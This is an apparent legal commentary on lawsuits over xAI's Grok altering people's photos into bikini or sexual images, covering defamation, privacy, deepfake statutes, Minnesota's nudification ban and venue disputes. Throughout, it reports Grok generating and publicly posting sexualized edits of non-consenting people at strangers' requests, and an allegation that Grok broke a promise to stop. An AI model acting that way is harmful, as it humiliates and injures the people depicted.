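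xAI can also argue that there is nothing shameful about wearing a bikini. Ohio Doe and others may have more explicit images, but the press hasn't described them in enough detail to tell. Jane Doe's answer is that the damage comes from the implied choice. A person who appears to have posted a revealing picture of herself may face trouble at work, and California's definition of libel covers statements that tend to injure someone in her occupation.

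If a judge thinks viewers would need extra information to see why the picture was damaging, Doe will have to prove a financial loss. Her five unpaid hours could then matter, although xAI would say she lost them because she was removing the picture and coping with the stress, not because her reputation was damaged.

South Carolina Roe has a much weaker defamation claim than the other plaintiffs. Defamation requires that a false statement reach a third party who understands it as true. The person who asked Grok for the images of her knew they were false, and nobody alleges that the images appeared on X.

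### Whose knowledge counts when software publishes

Doe's lawyers want one of the questions answered for the whole class to be whether Grok made and posted the images "knowing they were false". The law has no established way to decide what software knows, so a court will almost certainly consider whether people at xAI knew or were careless.

Doe may need to prove only negligence to recover ordinary damages. In *Brown v. Kelly Broadcasting* (1989), the California Supreme Court held that a private person suing for defamation must prove negligence but need not prove that the publisher knew the statement was false. A jury could find it negligent to let software post altered photos of strangers without human review or a working filter.

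Her lawyers also allege malice, which could help them win punitive damages. Malice is a much harder standard to apply to a company whose staff never saw the picture. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that the state of mind required for malice had to be "brought home to the persons" responsible for the publication. The newspaper had stories in its own files that contradicted an advertisement it printed, but the Court held that this wasn't enough. No one at xAI seems to have been responsible for Doe's picture in that sense.

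*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) is the only major American ruling on defamation by a chatbot. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement, and the host sued. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and did not believe the answer, and partly because the host had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.

Doe can distinguish that case because ChatGPT was supposed to give a correct answer and made a mistake, whereas an image editor that replaces someone's clothes is supposed to show something that never happened. Its makers know in advance that the result will be false, even though they don't know who will be in it. She should therefore argue that xAI made its decision when it let Grok post such pictures automatically. That seems a sensible way to apply the older law, because otherwise a company could avoid any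 finding of malice by making sure no employee looked at the pictures.

The period after Doe complained could also support a claim. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), someone had written an insulting message about a woman, with her telephone number, on a tavern's toilet wall. Her husband asked the bartender to remove it, and the bartender said he was busy. A California appeals court held that a jury could find the owners liable for leaving the message up, because the bartender knew about it.

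Doe told both Grok and X about her picture on 3 January, and it stayed up for three days. But telling Grok is different from telling an employee such as a bartender, because Grok is a program that may not pass complaints to anyone. Her reports to X went to a company she isn't suing. She would have to show that one of these messages reached somebody at xAI, or that xAI offered Grok as a place to complain and should be held responsible for ignoring complaints made there. Because of Section 230, the argument also works only if the picture counts as xAI's own content.

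California law allows punitive damages against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent acted with malice or approved of it. What Musk and his executives knew in the first days of January could therefore determine how much xAI has to pay, even if it has little bearing on whether the picture was defamatory.

### Distress, before and after the outcry

A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress requires outrageous conduct, meaning conduct beyond what a civilised community tolerates. The defendant must have meant to cause distress or recklessly ignored the likelihood of it, and the distress must be severe. Nobody has shown that xAI wanted to hurt Doe, so she will probably have to rely on recklessness.

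Her claim could fail under California law, which requires the defendant to direct the outrageous conduct at the plaintiff, or do it in the presence of a plaintiff it is aware of. The state's Supreme Court held this in *Christensen v. Superior Court* (1991), in which families sued funeral businesses that had allegedly mishandled their relatives' remains. Two years later, in the *Potter* case over toxic waste, the court asked whether Firestone had known that the particular neighbours suing it were drinking the water.

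xAI didn't know that Doe existed when Grok altered her photo. The outrageous acts her lawyers list are also the same four faults they allege in Grok's design. Those were decisions about everyone who might use Grok or appear in its pictures. Her lawyers would do better to emphasise the edit itself. Grok took one woman's photo, changed how her body looked and posted the result under her own post, which is about as personal as conduct can be. They would still need the judge to treat Grok's action as xAI's.

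By contrast, xAI knew Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children. According to Baldocchi, she alleges that Grok promised to stop making sexualized images of her, and that the defendants then retaliated by cutting off the income from her X account and generating many more such images. If she proves that, she should easily satisfy the *Christensen* rule.

Whether xAI was reckless depends on which date is considered. Before the public outcry, it treated Grok's permissiveness as a selling point. The complaint quotes an employee who announced in August 2025 that Grok Imagine had "a spicy mode that can do nudity". On 2 January, the day before Doe found her picture, Musk posted "Poor Grok" with a laughing emoji, and the plaintiffs in another suit say he was making light of the trend for putting women and children in bikinis, according to Law360's *Grok Makes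 Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say*. If they are right, the head of the company knew about the trend and joked about it while the feature was still open to everyone, which would be better evidence of recklessness toward Doe than anything xAI did later.

Baldocchi reports the view of Copyleaks, an AI-detection company, that adult performers started the trend by asking Grok for sexual pictures of themselves. xAI could argue that it first saw people using the tool on their own photos. But Copyleaks' analysis, published on 31 December, already described people requesting such pictures of others without their consent.

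xAI can cite its response to the outcry, first the paywall and then the ban on such edits by @grok, as proof that it cared. Doe's lawyers cite the paywall as proof that it wanted to profit from the abuse. Neither step could have caused Doe's distress, because both came after X had removed her picture. They matter to her case only as clues to xAI's attitude a few days earlier, and the clues are mixed. A company indifferent to the harm would not have announced a ban, but one that took it seriously would hardly have begun by charging for access. People whose photos Grok altered for subscribers between 8 and 14 January should have the best evidence of recklessness, since by then the company undoubtedly knew what was happening.

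Doe must also show that her distress was severe, and California courts set a high standard for that. In *Hughes v. Pair* (2009), the state's Supreme Court held that anxiety, agitation and an upset stomach did not meet it. Doe alleges panic and continuing fear, but the January complaint doesn't mention medical treatment. A jury could still find her distress severe, given what the picture showed and how little control she had over it.

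Judge Pitts wrote in July that such deepfakes could cause emotional distress and damage people's reputations and employment, according to internetcases. He was deciding whether the plaintiffs could keep their names private, so he did not have to find that any of them had suffered severe distress.

According to Bot Mutiny, Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that after she reported her images, X hid them only from her, and everyone else could still see them. If that also happened to some of the people Doe wants to represent, they may have believed the pictures were gone while others were still looking at them. That would be a reason to sue X as well as xAI.

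### Privacy in a photo she had posted

The intrusion claim covers ordinary spying, such as hiding a camera in someone's bedroom. In *Shulman v. Group W Productions* (1998), the California Supreme Court required an intrusion into a private place, conversation or matter, in a manner that a reasonable person would find highly offensive.

Doe should be able to meet the second requirement fairly easily, but the first is a serious problem because she had posted her photo on X, where anyone could see it. Grok did not break into her account or obtain a private picture.

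Doe's lawyers can reply that she made public a photo of herself in clothes and never showed the body underneath. That is a good answer to any suggestion that she consented, but a weaker one to the claim's first requirement, because Grok generated the body in the altered picture and so uncovered nothing she had hidden. Her best response to Section 230 also depends on Grok having made up the body, so her lawyers would find it awkward to argue in this claim that Grok exposed hers.

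The complaint avoids this difficulty by defining privacy more broadly, as control over "the creation of images" that show a person in a sexualized or revealing way. Many people would agree that they should have that control. A court could extend the law to protect it, reasoning that a convincing fake humiliates its subject much as a real photo would. But *Shulman* concerned access to something private, and Judge Pitts would have to go well beyond it. The lawyers also say the intrusion was offensive because the images were "disclosed", which describes a different wrong, the publication of true private facts.

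Doe has more room to argue under the tenth claim, which relies on California's constitutional right to privacy. The state's constitution has protected privacy by name since voters amended it in 1972, and the right applies to private companies as well as the government. In *Hill v. NCAA* (1994), a case about drug tests for college athletes, the state's Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious invasion. Doe relies on two interests the court recognised, one in keeping sensitive information from being spread or misused and the other in making intimate personal decisions without interference.

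Her claim fits better with the privacy interest in making personal decisions. Choosing who may see one's body, or a realistic version of it, is an intimate decision, and Grok took that choice away from her even though the picture was false. The complaint makes a similar argument when it objects to images that "force" people "to look a certain way".

The amendment's history also supports her informational privacy claim. Its supporters told voters in 1972 that it would stop businesses from misusing information they had gathered for one purpose "in order to serve other purposes or to embarrass us". Doe posted her photo to share it with people on X, and Grok used it to produce an image that embarrassed her. xAI may answer that X's terms let the company use posts with its AI models, so users could not expect to keep their photos from Grok. But a user who accepts that a company will train software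 on her photos has not agreed to let it publish images of her undressed.

Despite these differences, federal courts in California often consider intrusion and constitutional privacy together, because both depend on whether the plaintiff could reasonably expect privacy and on how offensive the invasion was. If Judge Pitts follows that practice and decides that no one can reasonably expect privacy in a public photo, Doe could lose both claims.

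The problem is harder for New Jersey Doe, since he was already shirtless in the photo he posted. South Carolina Roe may have a stronger claim if the pictures of her had never been public. But someone she knew supplied them to Grok, so xAI would argue that that person was responsible for any intrusion.

### False light, which Doe did not plead

False light, another privacy claim recognised in California, fits the image more naturally. It applies when someone publicises a person in a way that creates a false impression and would be highly offensive to a reasonable person. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone learned a secret about her or that the false impression damaged her reputation. Doe could therefore accept that wearing a bikini is respectable and still object to being shown in one she never wore.

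Two old California cases show why it would not matter that her original photo was public. Both concerned a photo of a married couple, the Gills, embracing at their stand in a Los Angeles market. In *Gill v. Hearst* (1953), the state's Supreme Court decided that merely publishing the photo did not invade their privacy, because they had struck the pose in public. A year earlier, in *Gill v. Curtis Publishing*, the same court had let them sue a magazine that used the photo to illustrate love based only on sexual attraction. The couple had embraced in public, but they had not invited anyone to give the embrace a false sexual meaning.

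The Ninth Circuit reached a comparable result in *Solano v. Playgirl* (2002). The magazine had put a shirtless photo of a television actor on its cover, with headlines that could falsely suggest he appeared nude inside. The court let his false-light claim go to trial. The case would help New Jersey Doe because the actor could sue over the suggestion that he had shown more, even though his bare chest in the photo was real.

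The January complaint includes no false-light claim and gives no reason for leaving it out. Doe's lawyers may have thought it unnecessary, since California judges often dismiss a false-light claim that merely repeats a defamation claim. South Carolina's courts also haven't clearly recognised false light, so the claim would be of little use to the fallback group from that state. Neither reason is very strong, because the two claims don't overlap completely and Doe's lawyers already make three claims that depend on California law.

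For the three people whose altered photos Grok posted on X, false light describes the injury better than intrusion does. But the @grok name and the visible request would still suggest to many viewers that the picture was fake, and Doe would still have to show that xAI was at fault. Roe couldn't use the claim without evidence that her images reached the public.

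## Laws written for sexual deepfakes and whether they cover this image

Doe's complaint relies on general doctrines, although several statutes specifically address nonconsensual sexual images. Some allow much larger awards than the $750 minimum under California's likeness law. One federal statute lets a successful plaintiff collect $150,000 without proving a loss.

Doe's lawyers don't say why they left these laws out, but it's probably because nearly all of them cover only nudity or sexual acts, and Grok's picture showed her in a bikini. Some also leave enforcement to the government, or apply only to the platform that hosts a picture. No court has decided whether any of these laws covers the picture of Doe.

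### An intimate image and a revealing one

Since 2022, federal law has defined an "intimate visual depiction" as one that shows an identifiable person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, a woman's uncovered nipple, sexual fluids, or sexually explicit conduct. California defines nudity in nearly the same way. A bikini covers every body part named in either definition.

Lawmakers had reasons to base the federal definition on a list of body parts. They had real photos in mind, typically ones shared by a former partner, and people often post real swimwear photos themselves. A list also spares juries from deciding how revealing is too revealing, but it suits AI editing less well. Doe objects that a stranger decided how much of her body the public would appear to see, which happens with a bikini picture as well as a nude one.

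The definition mattered especially in January, when Doe was the only plaintiff. Someone who sues on behalf of a group must have the claim herself, so a claim under a nudity statute would probably have failed even if the images of thousands of other people were more explicit. Now that South Carolina Roe has joined the suit, the lawyers have a better reason to add such a claim.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

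President Trump signed this federal law on 19 May 2025. It created new crimes and a duty to remove images.

The criminal provisions took effect at once and make it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of someone online without consent. A digital forgery is an intimate image that someone made or altered with software and that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. If the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person depicted is a minor.

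Doe's picture falls outside the definition of intimate. If it had been a nude image, the stranger who asked for it would be easier to prosecute than xAI. Although the @grok account published the picture, the stranger could still be liable because federal law also punishes someone who deliberately causes another to do a criminal act. To convict xAI, prosecutors would have to show that the company knowingly published the image, but no employee seems to have seen it.

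Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know about. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, as The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* notes. If a platform ignores a request, the person who made it can complain to the Commission but cannot sue under the Act.

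This duty would have added little to Doe's suit even if her image had counted as intimate. X removed the picture on the third day, more than four months before the duty began, and she isn't suing X. The rule on copies could matter more to people shown in explicit images, since the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that pictures stayed available at their direct web addresses after X removed the posts.

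Doe's eleventh claim is based on California's unfair competition law, which lets a private plaintiff who has lost money or property sue over a violation of another law, even one that only the government can enforce directly. This would help only plaintiffs whose images meet the federal definition, because otherwise there is no violation to sue over.

### The federal right to sue, and a ruling for X

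Under section 6851 of title 15 of the United States Code, a person can sue for $150,000 if someone disclosed an intimate image of them knowing that they had not consented, or recklessly ignoring that possibility. The court can also award legal fees and order the defendant to stop disclosing the image.

Besides requiring an intimate image, the statute defines the person depicted as someone "whose body appears" in it. Congress passed the statute before image generators were widely available. xAI could argue that a body Grok generated is not the plaintiff's, however much it looks like hers. A plaintiff could answer that the law also allows her to be identified by her "likeness," but that word concerns identification and doesn't settle whether the body is hers.

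The performer who sued over pirated pornography in northern Texas relied on this statute. He also alleged that X had passed his videos to xAI. His suit failed in February 2026, partly because Section 230 protected X. *X and XXX (but No XX)*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes the ruling at length.

Chief Judge Reed O'Connor also ruled against the performer because the statute excludes commercial pornography unless someone produced it by force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion. The performer argued that the copies were a product of fraud because the person who copied his videos had lied about respecting the websites' terms. O'Connor replied that this reading would make the exclusion meaningless, since it would no longer cover almost any unauthorised copy. Section 230's exception for intellectual property did not help the performer either, because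 the statute he sued under protects privacy rather than ownership of an image.

Neither reason fits the Grok plaintiffs well, because they did not make commercial pornography and they allege that xAI's own software created the images. But O'Connor also described the statute as protecting people who intend to keep control of their intimate images, and xAI could argue that a woman who never took such a photo had none to control. It would be perverse to deny her protection for that reason, since she has guarded her privacy more closely than someone who took one. The ruling doesn't bind Judge Pitts.

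### California's deepfake statute

Section 1708.86 of California's Civil Code expressly covers computer-generated nude body parts presented as a real person's, so the body shown need not actually be that person's. The person depicted can sue someone who created the material and intentionally disclosed it, if the creator knew or reasonably should have known that she did not consent.

"Reasonably should have known" is much easier for a plaintiff to prove than actual knowledge. It would let her argue that xAI should have realised what strangers would do with a free photo editor that posts its results publicly, even though nobody at the company knew of her.

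A 2025 bill, AB 621, strengthened the statute from 1 January 2026, two days before Doe found her picture. It extended liability to anyone who knowingly facilitates the conduct or recklessly aids it, and let public prosecutors sue. Instead of proven losses, a plaintiff can now choose an award set by the court of between $1,500 and $50,000, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. The amended law has stricter provisions for services whose main purpose is making sexual deepfakes. Grok has many other uses, so xAI could probably avoid those provisions but not the general rule for creators.

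This looks like the best of the statutes in force in January for a plaintiff with an explicit image that @grok posted publicly. It doesn't help Doe, because her picture showed neither nudity nor a sexual act. Roe's difficulty is that the statute defines disclosure as making material available to the public, and Grok gave the images of her to one person.

### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act would give victims of sexual deepfakes a federal right to sue, like the one section 6851 gives people whose real images someone has shared. The Senate passed it without opposition on 13 January 2026, while lawmakers were reacting to the Grok images. When Doe sued ten days later, the bill was before the House.

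The bill would remove the argument that an AI-generated body is not the plaintiff's. It would also let people sue those who knowingly produce forgeries, which could help someone like Roe, whose images never became public. But it keeps the federal definition of "intimate," so it would not cover a bikini picture. American courts also presume that a new statute doesn't create liability for past conduct unless Congress clearly says so.

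An older federal law may be more useful to Roe. In 1996, Congress extended the ban on child sexual abuse material to pictures altered to show an identifiable minor in sexually explicit conduct. Another federal statute lets people who were victims of such crimes while they were minors sue for at least $150,000. Roe would still have to show that xAI, not just the Grok user, knowingly committed one of the crimes.

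### Minnesota's broader definition

In the spring of 2026, Minnesota became the first state to ban nudification technology outright, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*, although Texas and California already had laws aimed at operators of nudification services. Three women told a legislative committee that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual deepfakes of them and dozens of others. All but one of the lawmakers who voted supported the ban.

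The Minnesota statute, *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, defines nudifying as using software to alter or generate a picture so that it shows an "intimate part" that the original image of an identifiable person did not show. The result must also be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

The company that owns or controls a service must not let a user nudify a picture with it, and must not nudify one "on behalf of a user". That phrase describes @grok well, since Grok makes the picture at a user's request. The ban applies even if nobody publishes the picture, and the state doesn't have to prove that the company knew about it. The ban exempts software that requires a human user to apply substantial technical or artistic skill.

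Minnesota takes its definition of an intimate part from its sexual assault law, which lists parts of the body that it can be a crime to touch. The list includes the inner thigh, buttocks and breast. It does not specify whether they are uncovered, and people often show some of them at a beach. An edit that replaces ordinary clothes with a bikini therefore probably counts as nudification in Minnesota, even though the result contains no nudity in the usual sense.

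In its court brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office contrasts a competitive swimmer who chooses to appear in swimming briefs with a fully clothed person whom software depicts in them, and writes that the state's ban covers only the second picture. Doe describes almost exactly that kind of picture, with a bikini instead of briefs. xAI's best reply would be that viewers who saw the @grok name would not believe the body was hers.

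A person depicted can sue for up to three times her actual losses, including mental anguish, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a thousand forbidden edits could expose a company to $500 million in penalties. The statute does not change Section 230, so xAI could raise the same defence there as in California.

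Minnesota's ban took effect on 1 August 2026 and applies only to claims that arose on or after that date. Doe found her picture seven months earlier. Minnesota courts can hear a private suit under the ban only if the plaintiff or the defendant resides in the state. Doe lives in South Carolina and is suing Nevada companies with an address in California.

The table assumes that Roe's images show nudity or sexual conduct. Public reports describe them only as sexual, but the criminal charges against the person who allegedly made them suggest that this assumption is correct.

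| Law | Doe's bikini picture | Roe's images |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, crimes | Not intimate | Intimate, but giving them to one user may not be publishing |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | Not intimate, and posted before the duty began | Nothing on X to remove |
| Federal right to sue, section 6851 | Not intimate | Possibly covered, if an AI-generated body counts as hers |
| California, section 1708.86 | Not nude | Nude or sexual, but perhaps not disclosed to the public |
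| DEFIANCE Act, as the Senate passed it | Not intimate | The right kind of image, but made before any such law |
| Minnesota's ban | Probably covered, but too early and in the wrong state | Covered in kind, but too early and in the wrong state |

### xAI's case against the ban

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect. It claims that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The company doesn't defend nudification as such. It accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nude images of others without consent, and argues that the ban goes much further than that.

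Its first objection concerns images without nudity. The U.S. Justice Department made the same point in a statement filed on 18 August, writing that Minnesota's law might cover an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, while federal law would not. According to The Next Web, the department shared the state's aim and took no position on whether the judge should block the ban, but warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

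Minnesota's swimmer example is a good answer when someone edits another person's photo to humiliate them. It is less convincing for xAI's example of a satirist who depicts a politician as a shirtless strongman. The state replies that the ban exempts parody because it covers only realistic images. That is partly right, since no reasonable viewer would believe a cartoonish body was real. But satire can use a realistic picture and make the joke clear through a caption or the setting, and a viewer who understood the joke might still believe the chest was the politician's.

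The company also objects that the ban has no exception for consent. "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves," its lawyer, Robert Dunn, told the judge. Minnesota answers that an adult who wants a nude photo of herself can take one. The state relies on a federal appeals court ruling about a teacher who could not lawfully break the copy protection on a DVD but could show the class a film in other ways. The comparison works less well for an artist who wants to alter an existing portrait, or a person who would rather not undress in front of a camera, than for someone who only wants a nude photo.

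A better reason for the missing exception is that software can't verify consent. Lawmakers who wanted to prevent these images from being made could therefore reasonably prefer a flat ban, even though it also forbids some harmless edits.

xAI calls it unfair that a company can owe penalties even if it forbids nudification and works to prevent it. Minnesota's brief answers with xAI's own figures. In 2026 alone, the company said, it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, and police had made 244 arrests. The state sees evidence of software that its maker cannot control, while the company can present the same numbers as proof that it takes enforcement seriously. They support both readings, because an effective reporting system catches people only after Grok has responded to them.

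xAI says that narrower laws, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act and Minnesota's existing deepfake statute, would be enough. Those laws mainly address sharing. FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law* quoted a woman who had campaigned for the ban as saying that "the harm here is at creation". The attorney general's lawyers compare relying on the older laws to putting out buckets instead of fixing a leak. Roe's case illustrates the gap, because she alleges that she learned of the images only after the authorities had made an arrest.

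### Whose speech, and how strict a test

How a court weighs these arguments depends on whether the ban regulates speech or a tool. If it restricts speech because of its content, the state must normally prove that the ban is the least restrictive effective way to serve a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test, called strict scrutiny. A content-neutral law faces an easier test, which requires only that it not burden much more speech than its purpose requires.

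Minnesota argues that the ban regulates what a product can do, like a ban on selling lock picks. It also argues that xAI cannot assert its users' speech rights, because the company forbids them to do what the law prohibits. That policy complicates xAI's position, but courts sometimes let a plaintiff challenge a law for restricting other people's speech.

The state's claim of neutrality looks weaker because whether an edit breaks the law depends on what the finished picture shows. The same software can restore a torn family photo or replace a coat with a bikini, and the ban applies only to the second edit.

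A court could find that the new law restricts content and still uphold it. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to the state's law against sharing private sexual images and upheld it. The state's brief overstates that ruling by citing it as though such images had no constitutional protection. Unlike the new law, the older one also required proof about consent and the defendant's state of mind.

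xAI faces a further hurdle because it wants a court to strike down the ban in general, before anyone has applied it to the company. It must show that the ban's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Minnesota notes that xAI gave a few examples of harmless pictures but no figures on how common they are. The company seems to have a respectable case for narrowing the law and a harder one for abolishing it.

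Dunn told the judge that Minnesota could fix the law by focusing it on consent and distribution. Doe alleges that Grok altered her photo without consent and distributed the result publicly. If xAI raises free speech in her case, her lawyers can point out that she is not asking the court to forbid parody or consensual edits. They will have more trouble with xAI's use of the word "nude" in describing the state's legitimate interest.

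### Three refusals and a reversal

In his *Order*, Judge Donovan Frank (2026) refused on 31 July to stop the ban from taking effect the next day. xAI had asked for an emergency order two days earlier, nearly three months after the governor signed the law. Frank wrote that the delay suggested the harm was not immediate.

He refused again on 4 September, after a hearing. xAI had asked him to suspend enforcement during the lawsuit, but he found that the company had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. He also wrote that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The office's description of the law there as a ban on publishing nudified images is misleading, because the law forbids making them for a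 user even if no one publishes them.

Neither ruling decided whether the ban is constitutional. Frank called the constitutional issues "complex" and said he would examine them fully as the case went on, MPR News reported in *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). He did not discuss how likely xAI was to win, according to a timeline in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

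xAI appealed the same day. Frank then declined to suspend the ban during the appeal, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*.

On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, put the law on hold while xAI's challenge continues, as MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

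Judges normally consider a party's chance of winning before they grant an order like this, so it is a mildly encouraging sign for xAI. The court gave no reasons, so nobody can tell which of the company's arguments persuaded the judges. They evidently did not think xAI's delay of less than three months was reason enough to refuse. In February the same court had refused to block Minnesota's law on election deepfakes because a state lawmaker waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

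The scope of the hold is also uncertain. News reports describe the whole law as suspended, but xAI asked Frank to bar enforcement only against itself. The company sued only the attorney general, so the order may not stop a Minnesotan from suing under the ban herself.

### A different Grok in Minnesota

xAI restricted Grok in Minnesota while the ban was in force. According to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026), the company told the court that it had disabled nudification for users in the state and added location-based limits to Grok Imagine. The company also reported that moderation of image-editing requests from Minnesota had risen by more than 10%. These changes weakened its request for emergency relief, because it had less reason to fear penalties after altering its product.

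xAI's restrictions in Minnesota may also help Doe. One dispute in her design-defect claim is whether xAI could have built a safer Grok without ruining it. The company restricted the feature across the state within days while keeping the rest of the product available. xAI can reply that the Minnesota version also blocked lawful edits, and that a rise in moderation doesn't prove the blocks worked. Doe's lawyers would want records showing what that version refused and how many Minnesotans noticed the difference.

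## Whether the case must move to Texas or wait

Before any judge considered Doe's claims, xAI asked Judge Pitts to transfer the case from California to the Northern District of Texas, where X's terms of service require users to sue. It also asked him to pause the case because of related criminal proceedings. He refused both requests on 28 September 2026. Law360 and other public reports do not give his reasons.

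We therefore can't tell from the ruling whether X's terms bind the plaintiffs. Judge Pitts could have kept the case for several reasons, some of which don't concern whether the plaintiffs agreed to the terms. A company usually can't appeal an order like this until the case ends. It can ask a higher court for a writ of mandamus, an order correcting a judge's clear error, but courts rarely grant one.

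### What a move would have changed

Doe's answer to Section 230 relies partly on Ninth Circuit decisions such as *Lemmon v. Snap*, which don't bind courts in Texas. Federal courts there must follow the Fifth Circuit, which has read the law's protection more broadly. In *Doe v. Snap* (2023), it used Section 230 to reject claims that Snapchat's design had helped a teacher abuse a student, and the full court declined by one vote to reconsider. Doe could still have argued in Texas that Grok created her picture, because that argument rests on the statute's wording.

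Her three claims under California law would also have been less secure. The Supreme Court held in *Atlantic Marine* (2013) that when a judge moves a case under a valid forum-selection clause, the new court applies its own state's rules for choosing which state's law governs. A Texas court might still have chosen California law, since xAI's principal address is in Palo Alto.

The venue also affects which judges might hear the case. X has named northern Texas as the venue for lawsuits since November 2024, although its headquarters are in Bastrop, in the state's western district. *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk's ex* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Republican presidents appointed ten of the northern district's 11 active judges. The district assigns cases by the division where they are filed, so the person filing has some influence over who hears the case. One of its judges is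 Reed O'Connor, who ruled for X in the pirated-pornography case. He has owned Tesla stock and has sometimes declined to step aside from cases involving X, though he has stepped aside at least once. Eric Goldman told KQED that the company was "doing a form of judge shopping".

A company may name a single court simply because defending lawsuits in fifty states is expensive. The Supreme Court accepted that reason in *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), when it held a couple from Washington state to a clause on their cruise tickets that required them to sue in Florida. But a court near X's offices would have saved the company just as much, so cost doesn't explain why it picked this district.

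### When a forum-selection clause binds someone

A forum-selection clause is a contract term that fixes which court will hear disputes. It binds a person who agreed to the contract, even if she never read the clause. The company must show that she had fair notice of the terms and did something to signal agreement. The clause must also cover her kind of dispute, and the company she is suing must have a right to enforce it.

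If a plaintiff loses on those points, the court will almost certainly transfer the case. Judges normally weigh the convenience of the parties and witnesses when deciding whether to transfer a case, but if a forum selection clause is valid, they treat those private interests as favouring the chosen court. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Buried Forum Selection Clause Sends CIPA Class Action to Minnesota* (2025) describes a proposed class action that Janice Adam brought against the website CaringBridge in northern California. The judge agreed with her that the alleged interception of her communications had happened in California, but sent the case to Minnesota because she had agreed to a clause.

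The remaining exceptions are narrow. A plaintiff can try to show that the company obtained the clause by fraud, that the clause conflicts with an important public policy, or that the chosen court is so inconvenient that she effectively could not pursue her case there. In October 2025 a California judge moved an antitrust suit against X to Texas because the plaintiffs had not shown "grave inconvenience", according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). The best chance of avoiding a transfer is usually to show that no contract was formed.

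### From a ticked box to a line of small print

Lawyers sort online agreements by what the user has to do.

| Type | How the user supposedly agrees | Usual result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Scrollwrap | Scrolls through the terms, then clicks to accept them | Enforced |
| Clickwrap | Ticks a box or clicks a button that expressly accepts the terms | Enforced |
| Sign-in wrap | Clicks a button for another purpose, such as creating an account, near a notice that doing so accepts the terms | Depends on the design |
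| Browsewrap | Simply uses a site that has a link to its terms somewhere | Not enforced, unless the user knew of the terms |

Most disputes concern sign-in wraps. The Ninth Circuit, applying California contract law, asks whether the notice was reasonably conspicuous and whether the user's action unambiguously showed agreement. Courts judge the notice by how the page looked and whether people would expect terms in that kind of transaction. Someone opening a long-term account has more reason to expect terms than someone making a single purchase as a guest.

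### The "Got it" button

xAI argued that the three plaintiffs who use X had accepted the Texas clause. It said that each of them had twice clicked a "Got it" button on a notice about updated terms, and had kept using X through June, KQED reported. X's terms treat continued use as consent.

The plaintiffs' lawyers at Berger Montague answered that xAI had not proved that any plaintiff agreed to its terms. They said the company had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had never specified which plaintiff saw which. They also objected that xAI was relying on terms that had changed during the lawsuit.

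The missing screenshots are a weakness, because these cases often depend on details such as the colour of a link. X had trouble with this kind of evidence in *Taddeo-Waite v. X Corp.*, where it submitted a sign-up page from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and the parties disagreed over which screen applied. X still won in November 2025, against a man who had no lawyer. In *Twitter's TOS Formation Upheld*, Goldman doubted that the same evidence would survive a better-contested case.

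But xAI may not need the sign-up screens if the later notices were enough to bind the plaintiffs. Clicking "Got it" could mean only that a user saw the message and wanted to dismiss it. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to treat a click on a "continue" button as agreement, partly because the page didn't tell users that clicking meant agreeing. The wording around X's button is therefore crucial. If it said that anyone who kept using X accepted the new terms, the clicks are good evidence that the plaintiffs saw the notice, and their months of further use are good evidence that they agreed.

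One of the three plaintiffs opened an account in 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to future revisions. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), where a telephone company had posted new terms on its website without notifying customers, the Ninth Circuit held that a customer has no duty to keep checking a contract for changes. This plaintiff can therefore argue that the original agreement doesn't require the case to be heard in Texas. The "Got it" clicks could still count as acceptance, however, because a person can accept new terms at any time.

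Even a clause that allows revisions can fail in court. In August 2026 another federal appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration clause in a rent-payment service's terms because the company could change those terms at any time without notifying tenants. Goldman, in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, calls such provisions "toxic" for the whole agreement. The ruling would help the plaintiffs only a little, because it applied Maryland law and X did show its users notices.

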